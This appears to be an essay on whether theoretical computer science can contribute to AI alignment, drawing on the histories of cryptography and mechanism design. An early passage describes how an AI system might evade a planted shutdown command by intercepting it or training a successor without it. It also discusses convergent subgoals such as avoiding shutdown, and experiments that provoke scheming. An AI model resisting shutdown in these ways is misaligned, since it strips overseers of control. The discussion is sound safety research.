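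One critic replied that theorists have described attacks on image classifiers before anyone tried them on real systems. The critic also argued that the history of computer vision shows only that theory-based methods performed worse, and that a safe system might have to perform worse too. The critic seems right on these points. Theorists of cryptography specified what a cipher had to withstand, and a theory could do the same for neural networks without helping anyone build a better one. The point about hindsight is harder to answer, because a security reduction explains why a scheme resists attack, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one for a network whose workings nobody can explain.

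Scott Aaronson, a theorist who spent two years working on alignment at OpenAI, raises the more basic difficulty of stating the goal of alignment mathematically. Celebrated results in theoretical computer science show how a weak but trustworthy verifier can check the claims of a powerful but untrustworthy prover, but they apply only to claims that someone has already stated mathematically. In *Theory and AI Alignment* (2025), Aaronson asks how anyone would state "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" that way, and whether doing so isn't "like, 90% of the problem".

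Aaronson's discussion of hidden shutdown commands shows how this difficulty can return even when part of the problem has a definition. Suppose developers plant a secret instruction that turns an AI system off, and use cryptography to hide it so well that the system can't find it by examining itself. The instruction is then undetectable in a precise sense. But the system could surround itself with code that intercepts anything resembling a shutdown command, or train a successor that lacks the instruction. Developers would want a command that the system can't remove without damaging its own abilities more than it would accept. Aaronson presents defining such a command as an open problem.

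The example also suggests a partial reply to his objection. Goldwasser and Micali defined only one part of what people want from private communication, that an encrypted message should reveal nothing useful, and this was enough to found a theory. Theorists could likewise begin on alignment with a part as limited as a shutdown command, though nobody knows whether such parts would add up to a system that does what people want.

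Aaronson describes recent progress in alignment as almost entirely empirical, and reports the fear that ideas which work only empirically "will stop working when it counts". He does not advise theorists to stay away, but after several years in the field he still has no systematic account of what they should do about this, only a collection of problems on which they have helped or might help.

### Reasoning about systems that do not yet exist

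Adam Shimi argued in 2021 that alignment needs many ways of reasoning, and that theoretical computer science is a good place to find them. He compared alignment researchers to people trying to cure a disease that has not appeared yet. They can't collect data or test drugs, so the usual methods of science and engineering lose many of their guarantees. He thought theorists are unusually good at getting knowledge from unlikely places. For example, they learned from their failure to settle P versus NP by proving that certain techniques can't settle it. Shimi sees a similar use for the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, which gives researchers reason to avoid any argument that a system will be well behaved simply because it is intelligent.

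Shimi's most detailed comparison concerns the simplex algorithm, a method for finding the best plan under linear constraints, such as the cheapest diet that meets nutritional requirements. The algorithm is fast in practice but can take exponential time on rare inputs. Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng explained this with smoothed analysis, which takes the worst possible input, adds a little random noise, and measures the average running time. Shimi compares the inputs to a flat landscape with a few very steep peaks, where height is running time. A small random move from a peak will almost certainly end on the plain.

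Shimi applies the picture to convergent subgoals, such as acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown, which are useful for many final goals. Alex Turner and colleagues had proved a version of this claim for environments with certain symmetries. If one takes any goal in such an environment and shuffles which outcomes earn which rewards, most of the resulting goals favour such behaviour. Shimi treats the goals that don't favour it as the peaks, which are rare and hard to land on.

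A small example suggests that the comparison with smoothed analysis fails at an important point. Suppose a robot can switch itself off now, or stay on and later choose one of three rooms. If exactly one of these four outcomes is worth a point, three of the four possible goals require it to stay on. Turner's result involves this kind of counting. But shuffling the rewards is a large change, since it can move the robot's best option from switching off to reaching the second room. Smoothed analysis would alter each reward only slightly, say by at most 0.01. If switching off was worth the point, it would still be worth at least 0.99 and each room at most 0.01, so the robot would still switch off. The goal that favours shutdown is therefore rare in this example, but small changes to the rewards don't alter what the robot does. Small errors in specifying a goal may well be dangerous, but showing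 that would take a different argument. Shimi notes that neither Bostrom nor Turner claimed to know how people pick goals for AI systems in practice.

The premise that there is nothing yet to study is weaker than it was in 2021, because researchers can now experiment on capable AI systems. Aaronson says they have learned a lot about how to provoke scheming and how to look inside a model. Boaz Barak, who defended precise definitions in the dispute over provable security, expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he concludes that researchers can develop and test safety methods now, and he doubts that methods that show no sign of working on current models will work on later ones.

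Even so, as Aaronson points out, any model that a reputable company releases will already have said in testing that it wants only to be helpful and harmless. The tests can't easily show whether it will keep acting that way in situations unlike them, and theorists have few theorems about how a model behaves in such situations. Shimi's case for theory now depends on this gap in what experiments can show.

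### Four differences from cryptography

Much of the disagreement comes down to four differences between the problems, which do not all favour the same view.

- A cryptographer's adversary exists whatever the cryptographer does. In alignment the likeliest adversary is the system itself, and its designers have some influence over whether it becomes one. This supports Christiano's hope that alignment may be the more avoidable kind of problem. *ai safety mindset* argues that the two tasks strain designers in similar ways, because a system smarter than its designers may find unforeseen ways to optimize whatever it is optimizing. It needs no ill will for this, since a search for the highest possible score often ends in odd cases that nobody pictured. Christiano's point therefore helps only if designers can keep such searches away from harmful plans.

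- Cryptographers can state what secrecy means, while nobody can yet state what it means for an AI system to do what people want. This supports Aaronson's doubt and Dai's pessimism. Barak proposes to avoid a single definition and write detailed specifications, much as a country has laws. A system would follow them exactly where they are clear, and elsewhere do what ordinary people would find reasonable. Trevisan's complaint about incomplete lists of security requirements applies here. Barak relies on human judgment to fill the gaps, as courts do with juries, and he acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to make systems comply reliably when an adversary controls part of their input.

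- People design a cipher, and can choose a design that makes a proof possible. Training produces a neural network. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021), which Hendrycks co-wrote, contrasts ordinary software, which people program with explicit instructions and general rules, with networks controlled by "inscrutable weights". Developers train and test these networks on specific cases, which limits how much they can learn about the rest. This supports Hendrycks and Woodside. It is less damaging to Christiano, who analyses training methods, which people do design, and tries to allow for whatever network might result.

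- Cryptographers had decades to correct their definitions. Barak expects AI to exceed human abilities in a growing number of areas within a few years, and writes that "we don't have 50 years", which is how long airlines took to cut their fatality rate roughly a hundredfold. This supports Dai's fear that good definitions will arrive too late. It is no comfort to those who would rather rely on practice, since aviation became safer largely through practice and still needed the 50 years. Barak's own conclusion is that no single insight will make AI safe, and that developers need several imperfect layers of protection, as in computer security. That is closest to Shimi's view, and it would make theory one contributor among several.

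## What drew theorists to cryptography and mechanism design

Theory can help with alignment only if theorists choose to work on it. There are four obvious reasons earlier theorists might have chosen cryptography and mechanism design. The problems may have suited tools theorists already had, mattered in practice, or come with money and jobs. Or a few persuasive people in a few places may have drawn others in.

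Most of the evidence about motives comes from interviews that prizewinners gave decades later, when they knew how well their work had turned out. Papers, conference programmes and government reports from the time are better evidence of dates and funding, but they rarely record why anyone changed subject.

### A use for hard problems

Codes mattered in practice long before theorists took them up. Governments depended on them in both world wars, and Alan Turing and Claude Shannon worked on them. But nobody yet had a theory of how hard a problem is for a computer. *Turing and the Growth of Cryptography* (Rivest, 2012) credits Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns with founding that theory in 1965. Manuel Blum, Stephen Cook and Richard Karp then expanded it. In 1972 Karp listed 21 problems that theorists call NP-complete. A polynomial-time method for any of them would yield one for every problem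 whose solutions are easy to check, so most theorists doubt that such a method exists. This was bad news for most people. An airline that found its scheduling problem on the list, for example, had to settle for imperfect schedules.

Diffie and Hellman saw that people who use codes want some problems to be hard to solve. Suppose an eavesdropper has one message in both its original and its encrypted form. She can test any key by encrypting the original with it and comparing the result with the encrypted message she has. Finding the key is therefore a problem whose solutions are easy to check, and if all such problems were easy to solve, no cipher with a short key would be safe.

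One of Diffie and Hellman's candidates for a hard problem concerns powers and remainders. Alice and Bob publicly agree on the numbers 2 and 11. Alice secretly picks 3 and sends 2^3 = 8. Bob secretly picks 4, works out 2^4 = 16, and sends 5, the remainder after dividing by 11. Alice raises Bob's 5 to the power 3 and gets 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. Bob raises Alice's 8 to the power 4 and gets 4,096, which also leaves 4. They now share the number 4, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who saw the 8 has to find which power of 2 leaves that remainder. This is easy with 11, but if 11 is replaced by a well-chosen prime of many hundreds of digits, no published method for ordinary computers does it in polynomial time.

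Diffie and Hellman also gave theorists a flattering role in the history of cryptography. In the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, mathematicians had argued that ciphers were safe because they had so many possible keys. Codebreakers broke the ciphers anyway, which discredited mathematical proof, and designers came to trust a cipher only after skilled attackers had failed to break it. Diffie and Hellman suggested that the new theory of computation might restore proof as the best test of a cipher. Because the theory still dealt only with worst cases, they proposed research on typical cases.

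Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, who posed the problem of public-key cryptography in 1976, were not complexity theorists, and their stated reasons were practical. Digital hardware had become cheap enough to use in cash dispensers and computer terminals, and businesses would soon want to make contracts over networks. These practical needs explain why two outsiders posed the problem, but not why theorists took it up.

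### Poker by telephone

Goldwasser knew none of this when she arrived at Berkeley in 1979, according to *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview with Shafi Goldwasser* (Rosen, 2017). She had picked Berkeley after driving up the Californian coast and seeing the blue sky and green hills. She wanted to work on artificial intelligence, but few people there did, and she spent her first year measuring which instructions Pascal programs used most, for a project on computer chips. Then Blum took her on as a student. He taught a course on algorithms for number theory and ended it with a few lectures on cryptography.

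Blum described a divorcing couple in different cities who want to toss a coin by telephone to decide who gets the dog. Neither trusts the other to report the toss. Goldwasser thought of using powers and remainders. One spouse, Alice, would pick a secret power and send the remainder to the other, Bob. He would guess whether the power was in the upper or lower half of the range, and Alice would then reveal it so that he could check. A correct guess would count as heads. To prove the method fair, Goldwasser had to show that Bob could not do better than chance. She and Silvio Micali, another of Blum's students, found a proof, but it had a bug in it.

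Goldwasser and Micali next worked on poker. Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman had published a way to deal cards by telephone, but Lipton noticed that it could leak partial information, such as whether a card was high or low. Goldwasser and Micali set out to deal cards without leaking any partial information. The key idea came to Goldwasser in a seminar on another subject. When they took it to Karp, he asked whether it also hid every other kind of partial information. Answering his question led them to a general theory of encryption.

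Their method relied on the difficulty of telling squares from other numbers in arithmetic that keeps only remainders. They asked Lehmer, an expert in number theory, how he would guess if he had to. He said he would guess "square" for the smaller numbers, but this turned out to give hardly any advantage.

In *Interview with Silvio Micali* (Ibaraki, 2016), Micali attributes much of his work with Goldwasser to luck. He counts ignorance as a form of luck, because someone who knows only a few facts has less to search through to find the useful one. He and Goldwasser also had no reputation to lose if their assumption about squares proved false.

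When Rosen asked Goldwasser whether she had felt any pressure to give her work a practical motivation, she answered, "No, no. None." There were no startups and nobody was implementing anything. She and her colleagues told stories about telephone poker or identifying friendly aircraft to interest people in a new field. Communications of the ACM's *Proofs Probable* notes that the need for data security was much less obvious in the early 1980s than it later became.

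These memories are wrong in places. Micali remembers them both as first-year students, though Goldwasser had already finished a master's degree, and he describes the poker game as being played over the Internet. She dates their conference talk to 1981, but it was in 1982. Their 1982 paper has mental poker in its title, so they did not add the puzzle to the story later. Their lack of practical motives is harder to confirm, and people who have won prizes for curiosity may remember themselves as more purely curious than they were. Whatever their motives, practical importance had already influenced what they studied. Blum was teaching methods that others had invented for practical reasons, and Rivest, Shamir and Adleman had opened their paper by predicting an era of "electronic mail".

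Jobs mattered more to what happened next. Goldwasser went to MIT to work with Rivest and joined the faculty in 1983. Micali followed a semester later, and Goldreich came as a postdoctoral researcher. Goldwasser credits MIT with hiring people who used the tools of theory "a little bit on the fringes" of the subject. She and Micali taught an expanded version of Blum's course, and several of their students became leading theorists. Goldwasser and Micali needed MIT's support because, by her count, conferences rejected their paper on zero-knowledge proofs six or seven times, and some theorists discounted any result that rested on an unproved assumption, such as that factoring is hard. Goldwasser thinks the field gained acceptance partly because she, Michael Ben-Or and Wigderson found methods for computing jointly on secret data that needed no such assumption.

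### The NSA and the CRYPTO meetings

Diffie and Hellman ended their 1976 paper by inviting others to work in cryptography, where "a nearly total government monopoly" had discouraged participation. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects American ones, soon had to decide how to respond to the researchers who took up the invitation.

The best account from the time is Wallerstein's *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (1982), written for a panel of the US National Academies. In 1977 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which had published Diffie and Hellman, received a letter warning that papers at its next symposium might break arms export law. Joseph Meyer, who wrote the letter, gave only his home address but worked for the NSA. The IEEE went ahead, and professors presented some of the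 students' papers so that their universities would stand behind them. Stanford CIS, a centre for the study of law and the Internet, reports that the work of Hellman's group drew national press attention. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress research, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted on his own.

Other interventions were certainly official. When George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, applied for a patent on an encryption device, the Patent Office ordered him to keep it secret or face a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler. After public protests, the government withdrew both orders in 1978.

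In 1980 Inman also told the National Science Foundation (NSF) that publishing the probable results of proposals by Adleman and Rivest would harm national security, and suggested that the two men ask the NSA for funding instead. The NSF funded both, but required Adleman to report anything that might need classifying and to delay publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to this wording and negotiated a different version for Rivest, whose grant arrived nine months after Adleman's.

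By then the NSA had missed its best chance to intervene. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work*, an essay by the cryptographer Phillip Rogaway, draws on an internal NSA history to explain how. As quoted in *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, the agency had reviewed the grant application that led to RSA, the encryption method of Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, but "the wording was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Abstract research was hard to police partly because officials could not tell what it would lead to.

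In 1981 researchers held the first CRYPTO conference, and a year later they founded the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which promised to advance the subject and serve the public welfare. Koblitz considers the founding of CRYPTO an act of defiance. He also remembers meetings so rowdy that the organisers had to make a rule that people could throw only empty beer cans at the speakers. Koblitz is an insider recalling events from decades earlier, and the organisers may also have had more practical reasons, such as wanting somewhere to present their papers.

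The NSA may have deterred people from cryptography or attracted them to it. According to Wallerstein, in 1982 researchers could voluntarily send papers to the agency for review when they submitted them to journals. The agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about two, which the parties settled. The field then had "only a few dozen researchers", and the agency expected more to join as private companies took an interest. Other reports treated deterrence as a serious danger. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reports that the 1982 panel thought a policy of secrecy would chill science and eventually weaken national security.

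The growth of the field doesn't prove that government pressure failed to deter students, because nobody counted those who read about secrecy orders and chose another subject. But the pressure fell most heavily on people trying to patent devices, and theorists felt it least. Goldwasser's account of her years at Berkeley doesn't mention it. The publicity may have attracted some rebels, but there is no sign that it brought in the theorists who wrote the field's definitions.

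### What cryptography gave back

Other theorists kept up with cryptography partly because it was useful to them. In 1982 Blum and Micali, and separately Andrew Yao, showed how to stretch a short random seed into a long sequence that no efficient procedure can tell from coin flips, if certain problems are hard. These sequences, called pseudorandom, are useful well beyond codes. Suppose an algorithm flips 1,000 coins and gives the right answer for three quarters of the possible sequences of flips. No computer could try all 2^1000 sequences. But if a generator could stretch 20-bit seeds into sequences that worked just as well for this algorithm, a computer could run the algorithm on the sequences from all 2^20 seeds, about a million, and get the right answer by majority, without any randomness. Such results connect two central questions in theoretical computer science, which problems are hard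 and how much randomness helps.

Cryptographers also changed what theorists meant by a proof. Suppose a wine expert claims that two wines taste different, and a customer who can't taste any difference wants to check. The customer secretly flips a coin to decide which wine to pour, and asks the expert to name it. If the wines do taste different, the expert is always right. If they taste the same, the expert has to guess, and has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right ten times in a row. This is an interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a more capable prover and accepts a tiny chance of error. It is also a zero-knowledge proof, because an honest customer ends up convinced but no better at telling the wines apart.

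Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff came to interactive proofs from cryptography. At the conference where they presented the idea, László Babai presented a very similar one, developed to classify problems in algebra. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser later proved that the two versions were equally powerful. So theorists might well have found interactive proofs without cryptography. Zero knowledge came more clearly from cryptography, since it began with the need to prove something about encrypted cards without revealing them.

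Later results were stronger than anyone had expected. In *Congratulations, Noam* (Dick and Ken, 2016), the theorists Richard Lipton and Kenneth Regan recall a paper by Nisan, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow and Howard Karloff that prepared the way for a famous theorem about interactive proofs. The theorem implies that a verifier with little time can check any answer that a computer could work out using a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. Lipton also ranks Nisan's early work on pseudorandom generators as "of first order". Nisan, who would later take theorists into mechanism design, had therefore made his name partly on two ideas that came out of theorists' adoption of cryptography.

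### A network that nobody controls

Nisan changed subject in the mid-1990s. The introduction to an interview with him, a16z crypto's *The 'useless' theory behind modern SNARKs (ft. Gödel Prize winner Noam Nisan)*, says that he deliberately left a field in which he was already a leading researcher, after the arrival of the web made him wonder how to get independent people on the Internet to cooperate when they want different things. This later account comes from the crypto arm of a venture capital firm, which has an interest in stories about technology inspiring research, but it agrees with what Nisan and Ronen wrote at the time about computers with different owners.

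The announcement for a 2001 workshop gave the same reason more generally. It said that the Internet was changing computer science's research agenda and that a new area was forming between computing, game theory and economics. Practical importance was therefore a more direct motive here than it had been for Goldwasser and Micali, at least in what people wrote down.

The problems also suited tools that theorists already had. Dick and Ken think the genius of Nisan and Ronen's paper was that it related social questions to existing theories of distributed computing and communication. Suppose, for example, that a government sells 30 radio licences and a company's valuation of each depends on which others it gets. To report its preferences in full, the company would have to price all 2^30 − 1 possible combinations, which is more than a billion. An economist could assume that bidders know and report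 their values. But Nisan was an expert in communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to work something out together, and would naturally have asked how much the bidders needed to communicate.

Christos Papadimitriou, a complexity theorist at Berkeley, did much to explain economics to his fellow theorists. The programme of IEEE FOCS (2001), one of the field's two main conferences, lists a two-hour tutorial by him on 14 October, which he called an introduction to game theory and mathematical economics for theoretical computer scientists. He gave the opening lecture at the workshop on 31 October.

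### The 2001 workshop

The workshop was held at DIMACS, a centre for discrete mathematics and theoretical computer science at Rutgers University. Nisan organised it with Vijay Vazirani, who had been in Blum's class with Goldwasser and Micali some twenty years earlier. The programme, DIMACS (2001), lists 32 main talks and another 14 at an informal evening session. The speakers included economists as well as computer scientists, and each field was already using the other's tools. Ilya Segal, an economist at Stanford, spoke on the communication complexity of dividing up goods. Michael Rothkopf, who studied auctions at Rutgers, warned in a five-minute evening talk that "the Devil is in the details", which was also Roth's view of market design.

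Fortnow attended the workshop and recalls it in *20 Years of Algorithmic Game Theory* (Computational Complexity, 2021). He describes himself as one of the "interested but uninitiated" people the announcement had invited, and calls the workshop "quite the coming out party" for the field. His highlight was a panel on how computer scientists and game theorists differ in method. The panellists included Papadimitriou, the economist Mark Satterthwaite and John Nash, who had won a Nobel prize for his work on equilibrium.

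Fortnow remembers them discussing competitive analysis, in which a computer scientist compares a method's result with the best result possible for someone who knew everything in advance. This differs from an economist's usual approach. Suppose a seller has one buyer, and the most the buyer will pay is some whole number of dollars from 1 to 64. An economist might assume that all 64 values are equally likely. The best fixed price is then $32 or $33, and the seller earns $16.50 on average. But if the buyer will pay only $20, the seller earns nothing.

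A computer scientist might assume nothing about how likely each value is and have the seller pick a price at random from $1, $2, $4, $8, $16, $32 and $64. The buyer accepts any price up to what the item is worth to her. A buyer who will pay $20 accepts the first five prices, which add up to $31, so the seller earns $31/7, or about $4.43, on average. Whatever the buyer's value, the seller earns at least a seventh of it on average. However, if the economist's assumption is correct, the random price brings in about $6.24, which means giving up most of the income available under that assumption to protect against a wrong model.

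In hindsight, Fortnow thinks the real difference was that game theorists care most about models and computer scientists about theorems. A good model can make an economist's reputation even if the mathematics is easy, whereas a theorist would rather prove something difficult about an existing model. This helps explain why mechanism design appealed to theorists. Economists had already built good models, but nobody had proved the kind of theorem about them that theorists like. One reader of Fortnow's post found the differences easy to overcome after working out that "exogenous" means "part of the input data".

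Fortnow says that interest "exploded" afterwards, though he gives no figures and it had clearly been growing before. The ACM Conference on Electronic Commerce first met in 1999, the year of Nisan and Ronen's paper, and gave computer scientists and economists somewhere to publish together. Its organisers renamed it Economics and Computation in 2014, by which time much of the work had little to do with online shopping.

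Jobs in advertising auctions came too late to have started theorists' move into mechanism design. Only five of the 32 main speakers in 2001 gave a company as their affiliation, and none of those companies made its money mainly from advertising. GoTo.com had auctioned places in its search results since 1998, but Google began to auction clicks only in early 2002. Search companies later hired many people from the field, and Nisan worked at Google and Microsoft. The prospect of these jobs may well have attracted students after 2002, but it can't explain why Nisan changed subject in the 1990s.

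Prizes came even later, with Nisan and Ronen winning a share of the Gödel Prize 13 years after their paper and Goldwasser and Micali waiting 30 years for the Turing Award. Micali thinks people who want recognition do better to solve a well-defined problem that others already care about, which suggests that something other than ambition drew him to telephone poker.

### Comparing the explanations

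Governments had wanted better codes for centuries, but theorists took up cryptography only once they had the tools for it, within a decade of Karp's list. Economists had been studying mechanism design since the 1960s, and theorists had most of the tools they needed by the 1980s, but few of them took an interest until the Internet gave them a reason to care about selfish users. A good fit with existing tools therefore seems to have been necessary in both cases. Practical importance alone had not brought theorists to cryptography, but it may have been what finally brought them to mechanism design.

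Theorists could take up cryptography only once they could read about it. The history of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, helps to separate this explanation from practical need and funding. Rivest notes that GCHQ eventually announced that three of its employees had invented public-key cryptography in the 1970s, before Diffie, Hellman and the inventors of RSA. GCHQ had the problem, an obvious practical need to solve it, and salaries to offer. But its staff could not publish, and as far as anyone has disclosed, their discovery led to no theory of secure encryption.

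Funding for cryptography itself seems to have been the weakest attraction at first. The NSF and the US Navy supported the work that led to RSA, but through grants so general that the NSA saw no threat in them. General support for theory and a few open-minded hiring decisions probably mattered more. Military money became prominent much later. According to Rogaway's figures in *Reflecting on the moral character of cryptographic work*, the Defense Department supported fewer than 15% of the CRYPTO papers that acknowledged external US funding from 2000 to 2010, and 65% from 2012 to 2015.

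The role of particular people is the hardest to judge. Berkeley is part of both histories, through Blum, Karp, Vazirani, Papadimitriou and Nisan, who took his doctorate there in 1988. At the 2001 workshop, people from two universities, Cornell and the Hebrew University, gave ten of the 46 talks. But different people independently came up with several of the main ideas, including public-key cryptography, pseudorandom generators and interactive proofs. This suggests somebody would have found them without Blum's course, though perhaps later, and perhaps without a group of friends at MIT to turn them into a field.

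Better evidence could be gathered. If particular people mattered most, the early authors at CRYPTO and in algorithmic game theory should mostly be students or close colleagues of a few founders. If the problems were the main attraction, authors should have appeared in many unconnected departments at about the same time. Grant records and job advertisements would show whether new researchers arrived before the money did. Letters and grant proposals from the time would be better evidence of motives than interviews, although grant applicants have reasons to exaggerate practical importance. The most useful comparison would be with subjects that had equally good problems and enthusiastic founders but never attracted a community of theorists.

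## The early definitions of secure encryption

Theorists who took up cryptography in the late 1970s had a theory of hard problems but no agreed definition of a secure code. Over the next twenty years they tried several definitions, and each left something out. Someone usually revealed the omission by showing how to break a scheme that met the definition.

### Worst-case hardness and the knapsack

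An NP-complete problem was the obvious starting point, since hardly anyone believed such problems had fast solutions. In 1978 Ralph Merkle and Martin Hellman published an encryption scheme based on the knapsack problem, which is to find the numbers on a list that add up to a given total. The receiver publishes a list, and the sender uses the bits of the message to select numbers from it and sends their total.

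The intended receiver also has to recover the selection, so Merkle and Hellman began with an easy list and disguised it. In the list 2, 3, 7, 14, each number is larger than the sum of all those before it, so anyone who has the list can find which numbers make up a total by repeatedly subtracting the largest one that fits. The receiver keeps this list secret. She multiplies each number by 12, divides by 31, and publishes the remainders, 24, 5, 22 and 13, which have no obvious pattern. To send the bits 1011, the sender adds the first, third and fourth published numbers and transmits the total, 59. The receiver multiplies 59 by 13, which undoes the multiplication by 12 because 12 × 13 = 156 leaves a remainder of 1 on division by 31. The result, 767, leaves a remainder of 23, which is 14 + 7 + 2, so she recovers the bits 1011.

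The scheme was attractive because it was fast. Odlyzko estimates in *The Rise and Fall of Knapsack Cryptosystems* that with a list of about 100 numbers it could run more than 100 times faster than RSA. Merkle offered $100 to anyone who could break it. Adi Shamir found a way on 20 April 1982 and received his cheque within weeks, according to a *Science* story by Gina Kolata that a user copied to Usenet in *Knapsack Code Broken* (dhp, 1982).

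Shamir attacked the way the secret numbers were disguised. *Scientific American* wrongly reported that he had found a fast solution to the knapsack problem itself, an error Lenstra pointed out in *Integer Programming and Cryptography*. In the example, each public number multiplied by 13 is slightly more than a multiple of 31, because the secret numbers are small. Thus 24 × 13 is 2 more than 10 × 31, and 5 × 13 is 3 more than 2 × 31, so 10/24 and 2/5 are both slightly less than 13/31. The same is true of 9/22 and 5/13. With a list of 100 numbers, the fractions that belong to the smallest secret numbers agree to about 300 binary places. An attacker can look for nearly equal fractions with public numbers as denominators. Numbers of that size hardly ever have such fractions by accident, so finding them reveals the secret ratio.

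Shamir's main contribution, according to Odlyzko, was to notice that a recent algorithm of Lenstra's could find these fractions in polynomial time. The attacker doesn't need the original secrets. Multiplying the public list by 21 and taking remainders on division by 50 gives 4, 5, 12 and 23, which is another easy list. The same operation turns the total 59 into 39, which is 23 + 12 + 4, so the attacker reads the same four bits as the receiver.

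Hellman advised disguising the list more than once, but Ernest Brickell later broke that version too. Lagarias analysed a variant of Shamir's attack on the basic scheme and showed that the share of keys the attack fails to break shrinks at least as fast as 1/n, where n is the length of the list.

The knapsack problem may still be as hard as anyone believed, but NP-completeness concerns the hardest lists, and Merkle and Hellman's lists had a hidden structure. Diffie and Hellman had complained in 1976 that complexity theory dealt only with worst cases, so the inventors knew of the danger in general terms. Shamir knew of it too, and in *On the Cryptocomplexity of Knapsack Systems* he asked for a complexity theory that was "less worst-case oriented" and took account of the extra conditions that make a problem useful for codes. Yet in another early report, *The Cryptographic Security of Compact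 Knapsacks (Preliminary Report)*, he argued that under certain assumptions finding the hidden structure in a Merkle-Hellman list was as hard as solving knapsack problems in general. He went on to break the scheme, so either general knapsacks are easy, which few theorists believe, or those assumptions did not describe it.

Shimon Even and Yacov Yacobi had meanwhile designed a cipher, also based on knapsacks, that was provably NP-hard to break. Abraham Lempel showed that it was almost always easy to break because of its linear structure. As a simplified example, suppose a secret key consists of 100 bits, and the adversary learns from each intercepted message the sum of the numbers that the key selects from a known list. Finding the key from one sum is a knapsack problem. With 100 sums from different lists, the adversary can find the key by solving 100 simultaneous equations, which a computer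 does at once. The adversary has trouble only if many of the equations repeat one another. Such cases make the problem hard in the worst case, but a user who chose lists at random would practically never meet one.

Odlyzko also cites a result of Gilles Brassard's that gives a reason to doubt that public-key codes could be NP-hard to break. It implies, roughly, that if breaking such a code were NP-hard, every "no" answer to a problem like the knapsack would have a short proof. A "yes" answer has one, since anybody can check a list of items that add up to the total, but nobody knows a short way to prove that no such list exists. With a code, however, the receiver could prove either answer to "is the first bit of this message a 1?" by revealing the key. Breaking codes therefore looks like an easier kind of problem than the knapsack.

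Experts also distrusted knapsack codes because they could leak information about the message. In the example, 5 and 13 are the only odd numbers on the public list, so the odd total 59 shows that the sender selected exactly one of them. Odlyzko says that nobody ever found a way to exploit this one bit, but that people felt a good code should not reveal it. They were right, but no definition then in use explained why.

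### What a one-way function leaves exposed

Diffie and Hellman had instead asked that nobody be able to work out the decryption procedure from the public encryption procedure. They proposed doing this with a trapdoor function, which is easy to compute but hard to reverse without knowing a secret. RSA is the best-known candidate. One-wayness means that a function is hard to reverse on typical inputs, so this requirement avoids the main fault of worst-case hardness.

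But suppose a general will send either "yes" or "no", encrypted with a public procedure. An eavesdropper can encrypt both words herself and see which result matches the encrypted message she intercepted. She doesn't need to reverse the encryption function, however hard that may be. Sloan (1986), in *The Notion of Security for Probabilistic Public-key Cryptosystems*, makes the same point about any small set of messages, such as the numbers from 0 to 10. The attack works on every deterministic scheme, meaning one that always encrypts the same message in the same way.

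In 1982, Goldwasser and Micali raised two objections to encrypting messages with a trapdoor function, which they compared to a handkerchief over the face. A function that is hard to reverse on random inputs may be easy to reverse on English sentences, which are a tiny and highly patterned fraction of all inputs. In the same way, the handkerchief hides a stranger's identity but not your mother's. The function may also reveal part of its input while hiding the whole, just as you can still see a stranger's height and hair colour.

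The telephone exchange between Alice and Bob leaks in the second way. They raised 2 to secret powers and kept the remainders after division by 11. When the prime is large, nobody knows how to find Alice's power efficiently, but anyone can tell whether her power is odd or even. This is because only the even powers of 2 are squares in this arithmetic, and there is a quick test for squares when the divisor is prime. With 11 as the divisor, the squares are 1, 3, 4, 5 and 9. Alice sent 8, so her power was odd, and Bob sent 5, so his was even.

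The first complaint applies even to Michael Rabin's scheme, which has a security proof. To encrypt a message, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder on division by N, a product of two secret primes. Rabin proved that anyone who can recover messages from such remainders can also find the primes. For example, suppose N is 77, which is 7 × 11. We square 10 to get 100, which leaves a remainder of 23, and ask the codebreaker for a number whose square leaves 23. The possible answers are 10, 67, 32 and 45. If the codebreaker returns 45, then 45 − 10 = 35 shares the factor 7 with 77, and we have factored N. An answer of 32 would also work. The codebreaker cannot know which of the four numbers we started from, so this method works half the time.

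In *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984), Goldwasser and Micali noticed that Rabin's proof fails if the codebreaker can recover only meaningful messages. If we start from a real message, the codebreaker returns that message and we learn nothing. If we start from a random number, none of the four roots is likely to be a real message, so we get no answer. Rabin's theorem was correct for random numbers, but someone might still read all the English sent through his scheme without being able to factor anything.

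### Encryption with coin tosses

Goldwasser and Micali replaced "hard to reverse" with a requirement that an eavesdropper learn nothing useful. They gave it two mathematical forms. The one that cryptographers use most often is a game. An adversary who knows the public key picks two messages of the same length, m₀ and m₁. Someone secretly encrypts one of them and hands over the result, and the adversary outputs 0 or 1 as a guess. The adversary's advantage is

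|Pr(output is 1 when the message is m₁) − Pr(output is 1 when the message is m₀)|.

Someone who guesses blindly has an advantage of 0, and someone who is right 51% of the time on two equally likely messages has an advantage of 0.02. The eavesdropper who encrypts "yes" and "no" for herself has an advantage of 1. An encryption scheme has indistinguishability if every polynomial-time adversary's advantage shrinks faster than 1/k, 1/k² and 1 over any other fixed power of k as the key length k grows.

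The other form is semantic security. Suppose a clinic sends encrypted test results and 90% of them are negative. An adversary who always guesses "negative" is right 90% of the time without intercepting anything. Under semantic security, seeing the encrypted message can't raise that figure by more than a negligible amount. The same must hold for any other fact about a message, whatever messages people send and however often they send each one. In the 1982 version, Goldwasser and Micali required this only for yes-or-no facts that are easy to compute from the message. By 1984 they had extended it to every function of the message, including those that no computer can calculate.

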